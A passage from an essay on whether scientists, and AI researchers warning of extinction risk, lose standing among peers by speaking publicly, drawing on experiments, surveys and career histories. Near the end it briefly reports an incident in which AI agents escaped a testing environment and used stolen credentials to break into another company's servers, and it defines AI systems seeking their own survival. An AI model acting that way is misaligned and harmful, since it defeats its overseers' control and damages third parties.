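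Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, so this result may not apply to a campaign against nuclear weapons. An advocate's average credibility score can also rise while readers' opinion of his competence falls. All three experiments measured credibility using nine qualities, such as expertise, honesty and concern for society, and van Sebille and colleagues found that the advocate gained in sensitivity and care for society. Suppose an advocate gains 0.6 points on each of the three qualities that concern goodwill, loses 0.3 on each of the three that concern competence, and stays level on the other three. His average rises by (3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3)/9 = 0.1 points. The belief claim is about colleagues' opinion of a scientist's research, so it could be true even if the average rose.

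### Activists compared with popularizers

Researchers who measured competence separately did find a loss. In the first of two experiments in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, published in February 2026, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who shared findings with the media and gave public lectures. Both were publicly visible, so the experiment comes close to directly comparing advocacy with popularization. Readers thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive.

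The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations. With no tied ratings, roughly 56 percent of readers would have favoured the popularizer and 44 percent the activist. Some of this small difference may have come from the wording, because the activist also said he saw no strong divide between his research and his activism. A scientist who went to the same rallies but insisted he kept his politics out of the laboratory might have lost less.

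In the second experiment, with 636 people, the activist engaged in civil disobedience, while the other scientist stuck to research and teaching. Readers again thought the activist was less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less. Colleagues might therefore resent an activist even if they agreed with her and admired her research, because she could reduce the public's trust in them.

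*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,856 Americans read about protests against oil and gas drilling. Participants found scientists who joined a protest no less credible than scientists who only endorsed it. But no version included a scientist who stayed out of the dispute, so the experiment doesn't measure how taking a side affects credibility.

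### Scientists who display their politics

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found much larger losses. They first used language models to classify the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44 percent had taken a position on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality at least once, compared with 7 percent of ordinary American users.

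They then invented scientists and asked 1,704 Americans to rate five each. The profiles varied at random in sex, field, seniority and university. Each also had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made the scientist look like a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or politically neutral. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. These are the differences from the neutral profile:

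| Profile | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

In the whole sample, the penalty grew with the strength of the scientist's politics, whether left or right. A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. Readers also thought less of the research when the scientist was political, and were 42 percent less willing to read an opinion piece by the strong Republican than one by the neutral scientist.

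The breakdown by party shows that most of the penalty came from the opposing party, so neutrality protected scientists mainly because neither party saw them as opponents. Democrats didn't mind scientists who were Democrats, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist. The one clear exception was that Republicans also marked down the strong Republican.

A single tweet represented each level of political expression, so readers may have been reacting to something peculiar about the strong Republican one. A smaller experiment with 135 journalists used only the biographies, and they still rated the strong Republican 33 percent less credible than the neutral scientist, which suggests that the tweet isn't the whole explanation. They rated the strong Democrat only 5 percent lower, a difference that could be chance, but 62 percent of them were liberals. Conservative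 journalists instead marked down the Democrat, by 18 to 28 percent depending on the question. Journalists' preferences matter because journalists help decide which scientists become visible.

### Why party and policy may differ

These results may differ from Kotcher's because Dr. Wilson was a climate scientist writing about the climate, so readers could suppose that his recommendation came from his research. A scientist who displays a party allegiance gives readers reason to suspect that the allegiance came first. Readers may also dislike supporters of the other party, whatever they say about science.

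In another task, Alabrese and colleagues tried to separate a scientist's politics from the subject of the research. They showed each respondent an economist who had tweeted about a new paper, either on game theory or on the harm that restrictive policies do to migrants' health. The economist's biography was otherwise the same, and the tweet only reported the findings. Republicans found the economist who studied migrants 12 percent less credible than the one who studied game theory, while Democrats found that economist 8.6 percent more credible. Adding the words "advocate for equality" to the biography lowered the economist's credibility among Republicans by about another 5 percent.

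The subject of the research mattered more to these readers than the label. A scientist can apparently lose credibility with part of the public just by publishing an unwelcome result, without advocating anything. Something similar happened to James Hansen when he reported that the Earth was warming.

Readers' expectations may also affect how much they trust a scientist's message. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which readers learned either that climate scientists generally aim to inform the public or that they aim to persuade it. Readers who expected persuasion trusted a persuasive message more than those who expected information. Many people already expect advocacy from climate scientists. In a survey that van Sebille and colleagues cite, 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought that climate scientists should advocate specific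 climate policies. The same people might be more surprised by a chemist who endorsed a presidential candidate.

Experiments on such endorsements have had similar results. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticized partisan advocacy by scientific institutions, describes three of them, with 6,281 participants in all, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*. Participants who read the presidential endorsements that scientific journals published in 2020 and 2024 trusted science less than those who did not, and were more likely to think it lacked impartiality. However, readers may expect more neutrality from a journal than from a professor.

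The experiments also differed in design and date. Kotcher's respondents read one post by one scientist in 2014, while those of Alabrese and colleagues rated five scientists in a row, years later. Seeing several profiles could have drawn attention to the scientists' politics, but Alabrese and colleagues found similar results in every round, including the first, when respondents had nothing to compare. To find out whether party matters more than policy, researchers would have to vary both for the same scientist. Different groups would read about a climate scientist who recommends a carbon tax, supports a party, does both, or does neither.

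### From the public to colleagues

None of these percentages measures a loss of standing among scientists. *Advocacy*, the study based on interviews with climate scientists, points out that only other scientists can properly judge whether a scientist's research is objective. A reader who knows Dr. Wilson only from a biography and a Facebook post has to rely on those, whereas a colleague can read his papers.

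But scientists' peers also have political views. Alabrese and colleagues found that academics on Twitter tended towards moderately liberal positions on most topics. If academics judge one another as Democrats in the experiment did, a liberal campaigner would lose little standing at most American universities and a conservative one would lose a great deal. Two scientists could then truthfully give opposite accounts of what happens to researchers who speak out.

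Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists from around the world, including postdoctoral researchers, university faculty and people in industry. The team told them that the public gave scientists who kept quiet about politics a trust score of 7.2 out of 10, and offered a small payment for correctly guessing the score of scientists who spoke out. On average, the respondents predicted a 30 percent loss of trust. The measured loss was 16.6 percent, mostly because of the strong Republican profile. The other three profiles lost an average of 9 percent.

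Besides guessing the public's views, the scientists answered questions about one another. They generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions on subjects within one's expertise and inappropriate on other subjects, and they believed that their colleagues agreed. They expected that, on balance, opinions within a scientist's expertise would slightly help their reputation and opinions outside it would slightly harm it. If this is right, colleagues should have found Sherwood Rowland's campaign against CFCs, which rested on his own chemistry, easier to accept than Linus Pauling's advice on vitamins. Rowland's lack of speaking invitations suggests that expertise was not enough to protect him in the 1970s.

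### What German professors want from their colleagues

For *Academics’ Attitudes Toward Engaging in Public Discussions* (2022), Püttmann, Ruhose and Thomsen ran an experiment in late 2020 with 4,091 tenured professors in Germany. They asked the professors whether academics in their own discipline should become less or more involved in public discussions. A control group saw only the question. Four other groups first read a sentence or two about universities' legal duties, the public's expectations of science, the public's support for outspoken academics, or the risks of speaking out. Professors in the last group read that the virologist Christian Drosten had received death threats and that his colleague Hendrik Streeck had been sued.

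In the control group, 75.4 percent of professors wanted more involvement and only 3.1 percent wanted less. Reading about the risks reduced the share who wanted more by 6.7 percentage points. Among women the share fell by about 15 percent in relative terms, while the effect on men was weak. Reading about public support made no clear difference. Reminders of legal duties and public expectations mainly reduced enthusiasm, lowering the share who wanted much more involvement by over six points from 23.8 percent, and may have made professors feel they were being told how to do their jobs.

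The experiment measured professors' opinions about what academics in the discipline should do, not their own willingness to speak in public or their judgments of a particular colleague. The risks came from members of the public and a lawsuit, so the results don't show how professors respond to the fear of other scientists' disapproval.

Still, if most professors despised colleagues who speak in public, more than 3 percent would presumably have wanted fewer of them. Some who wanted fewer may not have answered, since only 11.2 percent of the professors who received an invitation completed the survey, and those who did had unusually close ties with the world outside universities. The experiment also left out assistant professors and others without tenure, who have the most to fear from their colleagues' opinions.

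### How to test the penalty claim directly

None of these experiments asked scientists to rate colleagues who were identical except for their visibility. Alabrese and colleagues came close in a later survey, whose questions appear in *Instructions of “Politicized Scientists”*. They asked scientists to imagine two researchers of the same age, sex, field and academic recognition. Both are equally active on social media, but only one shares opinions on politically charged topics. The respondents then say which of the two is more likely to be cited, get job offers and publish in top journals. *Politicized scientists* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that scientists were aware of penalties but also saw benefits. These answers are predictions about how other people will behave, so a scientist who expects the outspoken researcher to get fewer job offers may be wrong about other people's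 prejudices and have none herself.

A better experiment would ask scientists to evaluate an invented candidate for promotion, using a file with a list of papers, citations and a summary of the research. The files would differ only in one line about how the candidate spends some of her time. She might present a television series about fossils, campaign for a ban on a pesticide, or campaign against the same ban. In the control version, she would have a hobby that takes just as many hours, such as skydiving. Each scientist would see only one version, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing them.

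Respondents would first rate the quality of the research, to test the belief claim, and then vote on the promotion, to test the penalty claim. If they marked down the television presenter but not the skydiver, lost time could not be the reason. Comparing their responses to the two campaigners would show whether they objected to advocacy itself or only to politics they opposed. Half of the respondents should work in the candidate's speciality and half outside it, to test whether outsiders judge more harshly. The candidate's record should be borderline, so that even a modest prejudice could change the vote.

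Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from p₁ to p₂, researchers need about this many respondents for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50 percent of respondents would promote the skydiver and 40 percent would promote the television presenter, each version would need about 384 respondents to detect the difference. Detecting a drop from 50 percent to 45 would take about 1,560 per version, or 3,120 in total. To get that many at the response rate of the German survey, the researchers would have to invite about 28,000 scientists. Ratings of research quality would need fewer respondents, about 700 per version to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

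Even then, the respondents would know that no real career was at stake, and some might answer more fairly than they would in a closed meeting. A funding agency could avoid this problem by experimenting with real applications. It would send each application to four reviewers, removing the section on public outreach for two of them. Any consistent difference between the two pairs of scores would come from the outreach, because the research would be the same.

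But a reviewer would recognise someone like Sagan whatever the agency removed. For famous applicants, the agency would have to hide the name as well, and compare how much their scores and those of less visible applicants change when reviewers can see the names. Suppose visible scientists average 7.5 points anonymously and 7.2 under their own names, while the others average 7.0 and 7.1. The estimated effect of visibility would be (7.2 − 7.5) − (7.1 − 7.0) = −0.4 points, even though the visible scientists still had the higher scores. If reviewers guessed the famous names anyway, the estimated penalty would be too small.

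## AI researchers who speak publicly about extinction risk

Nobody seems to have run an experiment testing whether AI researchers lose standing among their peers when they warn about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. The evidence comes from honours, first-hand accounts and surveys of the field. The most eminent of these researchers have continued to receive honours. One who started as a student remembers colleagues mocking him, mostly before 2016, for holding the view at all. He later became a professor at Cambridge. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company and the researchers disagree about why, but neither cites poor research.

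### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke out first. He had co-written the field's standard textbook and won the 1995 Computers and Thought Award, a leading prize for young AI researchers. In *Diary of a Doomer*, part 2, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has argued with colleagues about AI risk since 2013, dates Russell's public warnings to a 2013 conference panel. In April 2014 Russell published an article about the danger with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark.

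Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took up the issue much later. They had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Krueger recalls that in the mid-2010s all three played down the risk. In May 2023 Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about it. The same month Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

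Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sources disagree about Hinton's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50 percent.

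| | Honours before | Prominent warnings from | Honours and appointments since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Computers and Thought Award, 1995 | 2013 | BBC Reith Lectures, 2021; IJCAI Award for Research Excellence, 2022 |
| Hinton | Turing Award, 2018 | 2023 | Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024; Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, 2025 |
| Bengio | Turing Award, 2018 | 2023 | Chair of the International AI Safety Report, from 2023; Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, 2025 |

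Some of this recognition is weak evidence of what AI researchers think of the recipients. Physicists chose Hinton for the Nobel Prize, which recognised work he did in the 1980s. Governments chose Bengio to chair the report, which they commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023, although about a hundred experts then agreed to work on it with him. Russell's 2022 award is stronger evidence because an international organisation of AI researchers gave it to him for his research, about nine years after he began to warn about AI.

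LeCun is a rough comparison, because he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but continued to dismiss the risk they warn about. All three were among the seven winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize, so the judges evidently didn't hold either opinion against them. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize and LeCun didn't, but Bengio, who shares Hinton's concern, didn't win one either.

Russell's critics did use his research against him. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers dismissed him as a "GOFAI" man, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning. They might have thought his research outdated even if he had never mentioned extinction, but that opinion gave them a reason to ignore his warning. Nobody could dismiss Hinton or Bengio for the same reason, because they had done more than almost anyone to create deep learning.

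These careers can't show what a junior researcher risks by speaking publicly. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and didn't need another job, a grant or a letter of recommendation. His colleagues also knew his work too well to infer much about him from his public appearances. Most people who hear a warning from an unknown doctoral student haven't read her papers, so they may judge her by the warning.

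### Mockery before 2023

Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer*, part 1, that he went into AI largely because he feared human extinction, and that he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after AI surpassed people. Krueger replied that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a popular book on the danger from AI, in 2014. Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors, said the worries it raised came from people who "read too much science fiction", and sent the research group an article criticizing an open letter on AI risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger writes that virtually everyone he talked to about the subject in this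 period openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

The hostility had mostly faded by 2016, when a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from doing serious harm. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as people might with a member of a cult.

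This is good evidence that the opinion was stigmatized, but not that publicizing it was. Krueger voiced it in a bar and on an internal mailing list, and his labmates would presumably have found it just as odd if he had promised never to speak to a journalist. He also doesn't report that anyone thought his experiments were poor. Bengio, his famous supervisor, disagreed with him at length when Krueger was only a master's student, which suggests some respect.

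Krueger did well afterwards. He became a professor at Cambridge and spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He also initiated the 2023 statement that Bengio signed, and has since founded a nonprofit called Evitable, according to the podcast For Humanity. His advocacy gives him a reason to tell his story as one of early ridicule and later vindication. Any students whom the labmates put off the subject would have no such story to tell, and we don't know how many there were.

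### Warnings from inside the companies

Since 2023 the best-known warnings from less eminent researchers have come from people at AI companies. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a thread that received more than 110 million views, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want), publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Other leading researchers had reaffirmed the warning within two days, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

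Hubinger's post came a few weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing. Those complaints are about his tact and motives, so someone could make either of them and still admire his research. Many of the people complaining were presumably not AI researchers.

In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, they expect blunt warnings to damage their credibility, though perhaps with investors or politicians rather than with other scientists. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that this caution backfires because when speakers act ashamed of a belief, listeners treat it as shameful. Such caution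 would also help preserve the stigma, as scientists do when they hide their outreach, because each softened interview makes the next blunt one seem more eccentric.

Other employees have complained about status within the companies. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story from 29 September 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, describes videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They said the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher, found it increasingly hard to influence OpenAI's direction before she left in 2024.

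Companies tend to give the most recognition to the people who make their products, so a safety researcher who never gave an interview might get as little recognition as one who did. Palisade also needed people who were willing to warn on camera, and an employee who regretted speaking out before would be unlikely to volunteer. Still, Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI appeared in the videos under their own names while working for the companies they criticized. Nanda put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

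Some researchers who warn publicly about extinction risk have gained influence. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Around the same time, he wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". OpenAI presumably appointed him for his expertise, despite his pessimism.

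### Two sets of peers

A safety researcher's standing also depends on whom we count as her peers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) built their own intellectual community outside academia. It has its own funders and fellowships, and a public warning that embarrasses a researcher in a computer science department may improve a researcher's standing in this community.

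This makes a penalty easy to miss. Suppose a new graduate applies to eight university departments and four safety organisations, and that each would hire her with a probability of 10 percent if she had kept quiet. Her chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. Now suppose that because she has warned about extinction on television, each department's probability falls to 5 percent and each safety organisation's rises to 25 percent. Her chance of at least one offer becomes

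1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.79

The researcher who warns is more likely to find a job than before, but her chance of a university job has fallen from 57 percent to 34 percent. If a study counted only whether people who warn found work, warning would appear to have helped her, but she might disagree if she had wanted to be a professor.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

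| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first two percentages add up to 120, so at least 20 percent of respondents agreed with both statements. They think colleagues exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. Since 43 percent called the risks overstated but only 17 percent called safety work a waste of time, at least 26 percent held the first view without the second. These respondents evidently disagree with the warnings without despising the research field behind them.

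Even a minority of 17 percent could matter, because one poor score can get a grant application rejected. But funders would usually choose reviewers who know the subject, and Field found that people who knew more about AI safety were less dismissive of it.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of the sample, and he recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study, so the survey can't show much about them as a group.

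The most often quoted figures come from older and larger surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

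Some AI researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that they suspected the questions reflected the concerns of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors had supported both AI Impacts and campaigns about existential risk. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on extinction, which they thought drew attention away from other problems.

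O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a very different question in a University College London survey, and their results look very different too. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked thousands of researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, only 3.4 percent named existential risk, while 5.1 percent named hype and 10.6 percent named malicious use, the most common worry.

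This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may well worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) into categories separate from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. The survey also had a low response rate. About 99,500 people were invited, and the analysis included 4,260 of them, or 4 percent.

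Nearly all these answers predate the large advances of 2025 and 2026, and newer studies suggest that concern has grown, at least among people who study the most advanced systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The team had invited 182 people, and some of the 25 who accepted came through a network of safety researchers.

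Even in an anonymous 2025 interview about runaway AI progress, one company scientist who defended the word "singularity", an old name for such progress, acknowledged that "it is mocked".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts ranked 24 risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the experts put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent, even with efforts to prevent it. But a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is far short of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

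None of this measures what AI researchers think of a colleague who warns publicly about extinction. Field's nine statements don't cover it, and O'Donovan and colleagues don't report asking about it. A future survey could easily do so by having respondents rate the same researcher, described with or without a newspaper interview about extinction. It could also ask respondents whether they believe in the danger, to find out whether only the sceptics rate her lower.

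### Disagreement with the warning

LeCun has argued that today's language models lack the understanding of the world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence would require. He also thinks that engineers will be able to give later systems safe objectives and guardrails, and that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent. He can hold these views without thinking less of the research for which he, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award, but he has criticized Hinton and Bengio's conduct. In October 2023 he wrote that they were giving ammunition to people lobbying against open AI research.

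The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the warnings on different grounds. In a 2025 essay they described AI as "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under control, like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and institutions change, which is much slower than the pace at which laboratories improve their models. They also worry that drastic measures against speculative dangers would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Elsewhere they have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because there is no record of similar events to base them on.

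O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. On this view, a critic can rank Hinton among the greatest living scientists and still give his estimate of extinction risk no more weight than anyone else's, because training neural networks isn't practice at forecasting what will happen to humanity.

AI researchers who estimate the probability of extinction could lose standing in the same way as scientists accused of making claims beyond their evidence. A colleague who thinks a 10 percent estimate has no basis may start to wonder whether the person who gave it is careful with her experiments. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fears of superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". His remark was about priorities, but a department that agreed with it would be unlikely to hire someone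 who worked on the risks of superintelligence.

Each side can also find reasons to doubt the other's expertise. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those least familiar with it were more likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer (0.23² ≈ 0.05), and people who already fear the danger have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less than the others about technical topics in machine learning. A sceptical engineer who noticed this might attribute a colleague's fears to weak technical knowledge,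 which is close to the inference that the Sagan effect describes.

Accusations of bad faith have become more common. Krueger writes that critics used to tell him powerful AI was too far off to worry about, but now call talk of extinction hype or a corporate scam. He answers that AI safety research is older than the companies that supposedly profit from it. Coxon and the employees in Palisade's videos insisted that the fears were not a marketing stunt.

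### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, Kelvin Chan (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

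OpenAI called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't describe the violations further.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers wrote that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made its staff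 less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The public record isn't enough to tell which account is right. It would help to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same policy for reasons unrelated to safety. If the company had only warned a salesman for sending a customer similar details, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

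Under either account, this was an employer's action, so it is little evidence of how the researchers' peers judged them. OpenAI hasn't said that their research was weak. The dispute was over their communication with an outside evaluator, so the company didn't dismiss them for being famous. The case resembles Stephen Schneider's in 1971, when a director fired him for using the institute's name without permission in a letter to a newspaper.

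OpenAI had put Christiano on its board a month before the dismissals. This suggests that it doesn't punish people merely for believing AI could kill most people, but it doesn't count against the researchers' account. A company may welcome a pessimist as a director and still dislike employees who share inconvenient details with an investigator. Other employees would notice both events, but they would probably think about the dismissals before answering an evaluator's email.

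### Do findings from other sciences apply?

The French promotion study is a poor guide to researchers at AI companies. CNRS scientists were permanent civil servants, and other scientists decided on their promotions largely from published work. A company can dismiss a researcher, keep her best results secret and lose money because of what she tells a newspaper. Secrecy makes the performance claim hard to test, since an h-index leaves out work her employer didn't let her publish. The French study is more relevant to the university researchers who made up most of the London sample, though few of the French scientists had large audiences and fewer still would have been calling for their own field to slow down.

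The finding that journalists seek out eminent people probably does carry over to AI. They will still call Hinton before a postdoctoral researcher with the same opinion. Publicly visible AI researchers who warn about extinction should therefore have better research records than their average colleague, whatever effect the warnings have on their careers.

The credibility experiments suggest that the public can accept a policy recommendation from an expert but can also punish a scientist from the opposing political camp. Field observes that debates about AI have become tribal, with people calling one another "doomers" and "accelerationists". If these labels work as party labels do, a researcher who warns of extinction would lose standing mainly with the opposing camp and might gain some in her own. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers.

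The chemical industry fought Sherwood Rowland's warning about CFCs, so nobody could suspect him of promoting its products. The heads of the largest AI companies, by contrast, signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A researcher at such a company who gives a similar warning can therefore face two opposite suspicions, that she is disloyal and that she is advertising. Leaving the company before speaking out, as Hinton and Coxon did, answers the suspicion of advertising, but few junior researchers can afford to leave.

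Public warnings have also become ordinary among leading figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Alan Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines the possibility that AI systems would rapidly build ever better successors. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. When so many strong researchers give warnings, their colleagues have less reason to take a warning as a sign of weak research. A student who says today what Krueger said in 2013 can name two Turing Award winners who agree with her, so the way he was treated early on is a poor guide to how she will be treated.

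Events may never vindicate these researchers as the Antarctic ozone hole vindicated Rowland. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to restore their reputations, while human survival would be only weak evidence against them. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a colleague considers them equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the probability that the first was right falls only from 50 percent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 48 percent.

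Colleagues will have to judge these researchers on smaller predictions than extinction. Safety researchers had long argued that capable AI systems might evade their overseers' controls, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers. The incident gave sceptics a reason to take the people who had expected something like it more seriously, even if the sceptics still thought they were wrong about extinction. Sceptics could also reply that engineers found the problem and nobody died.
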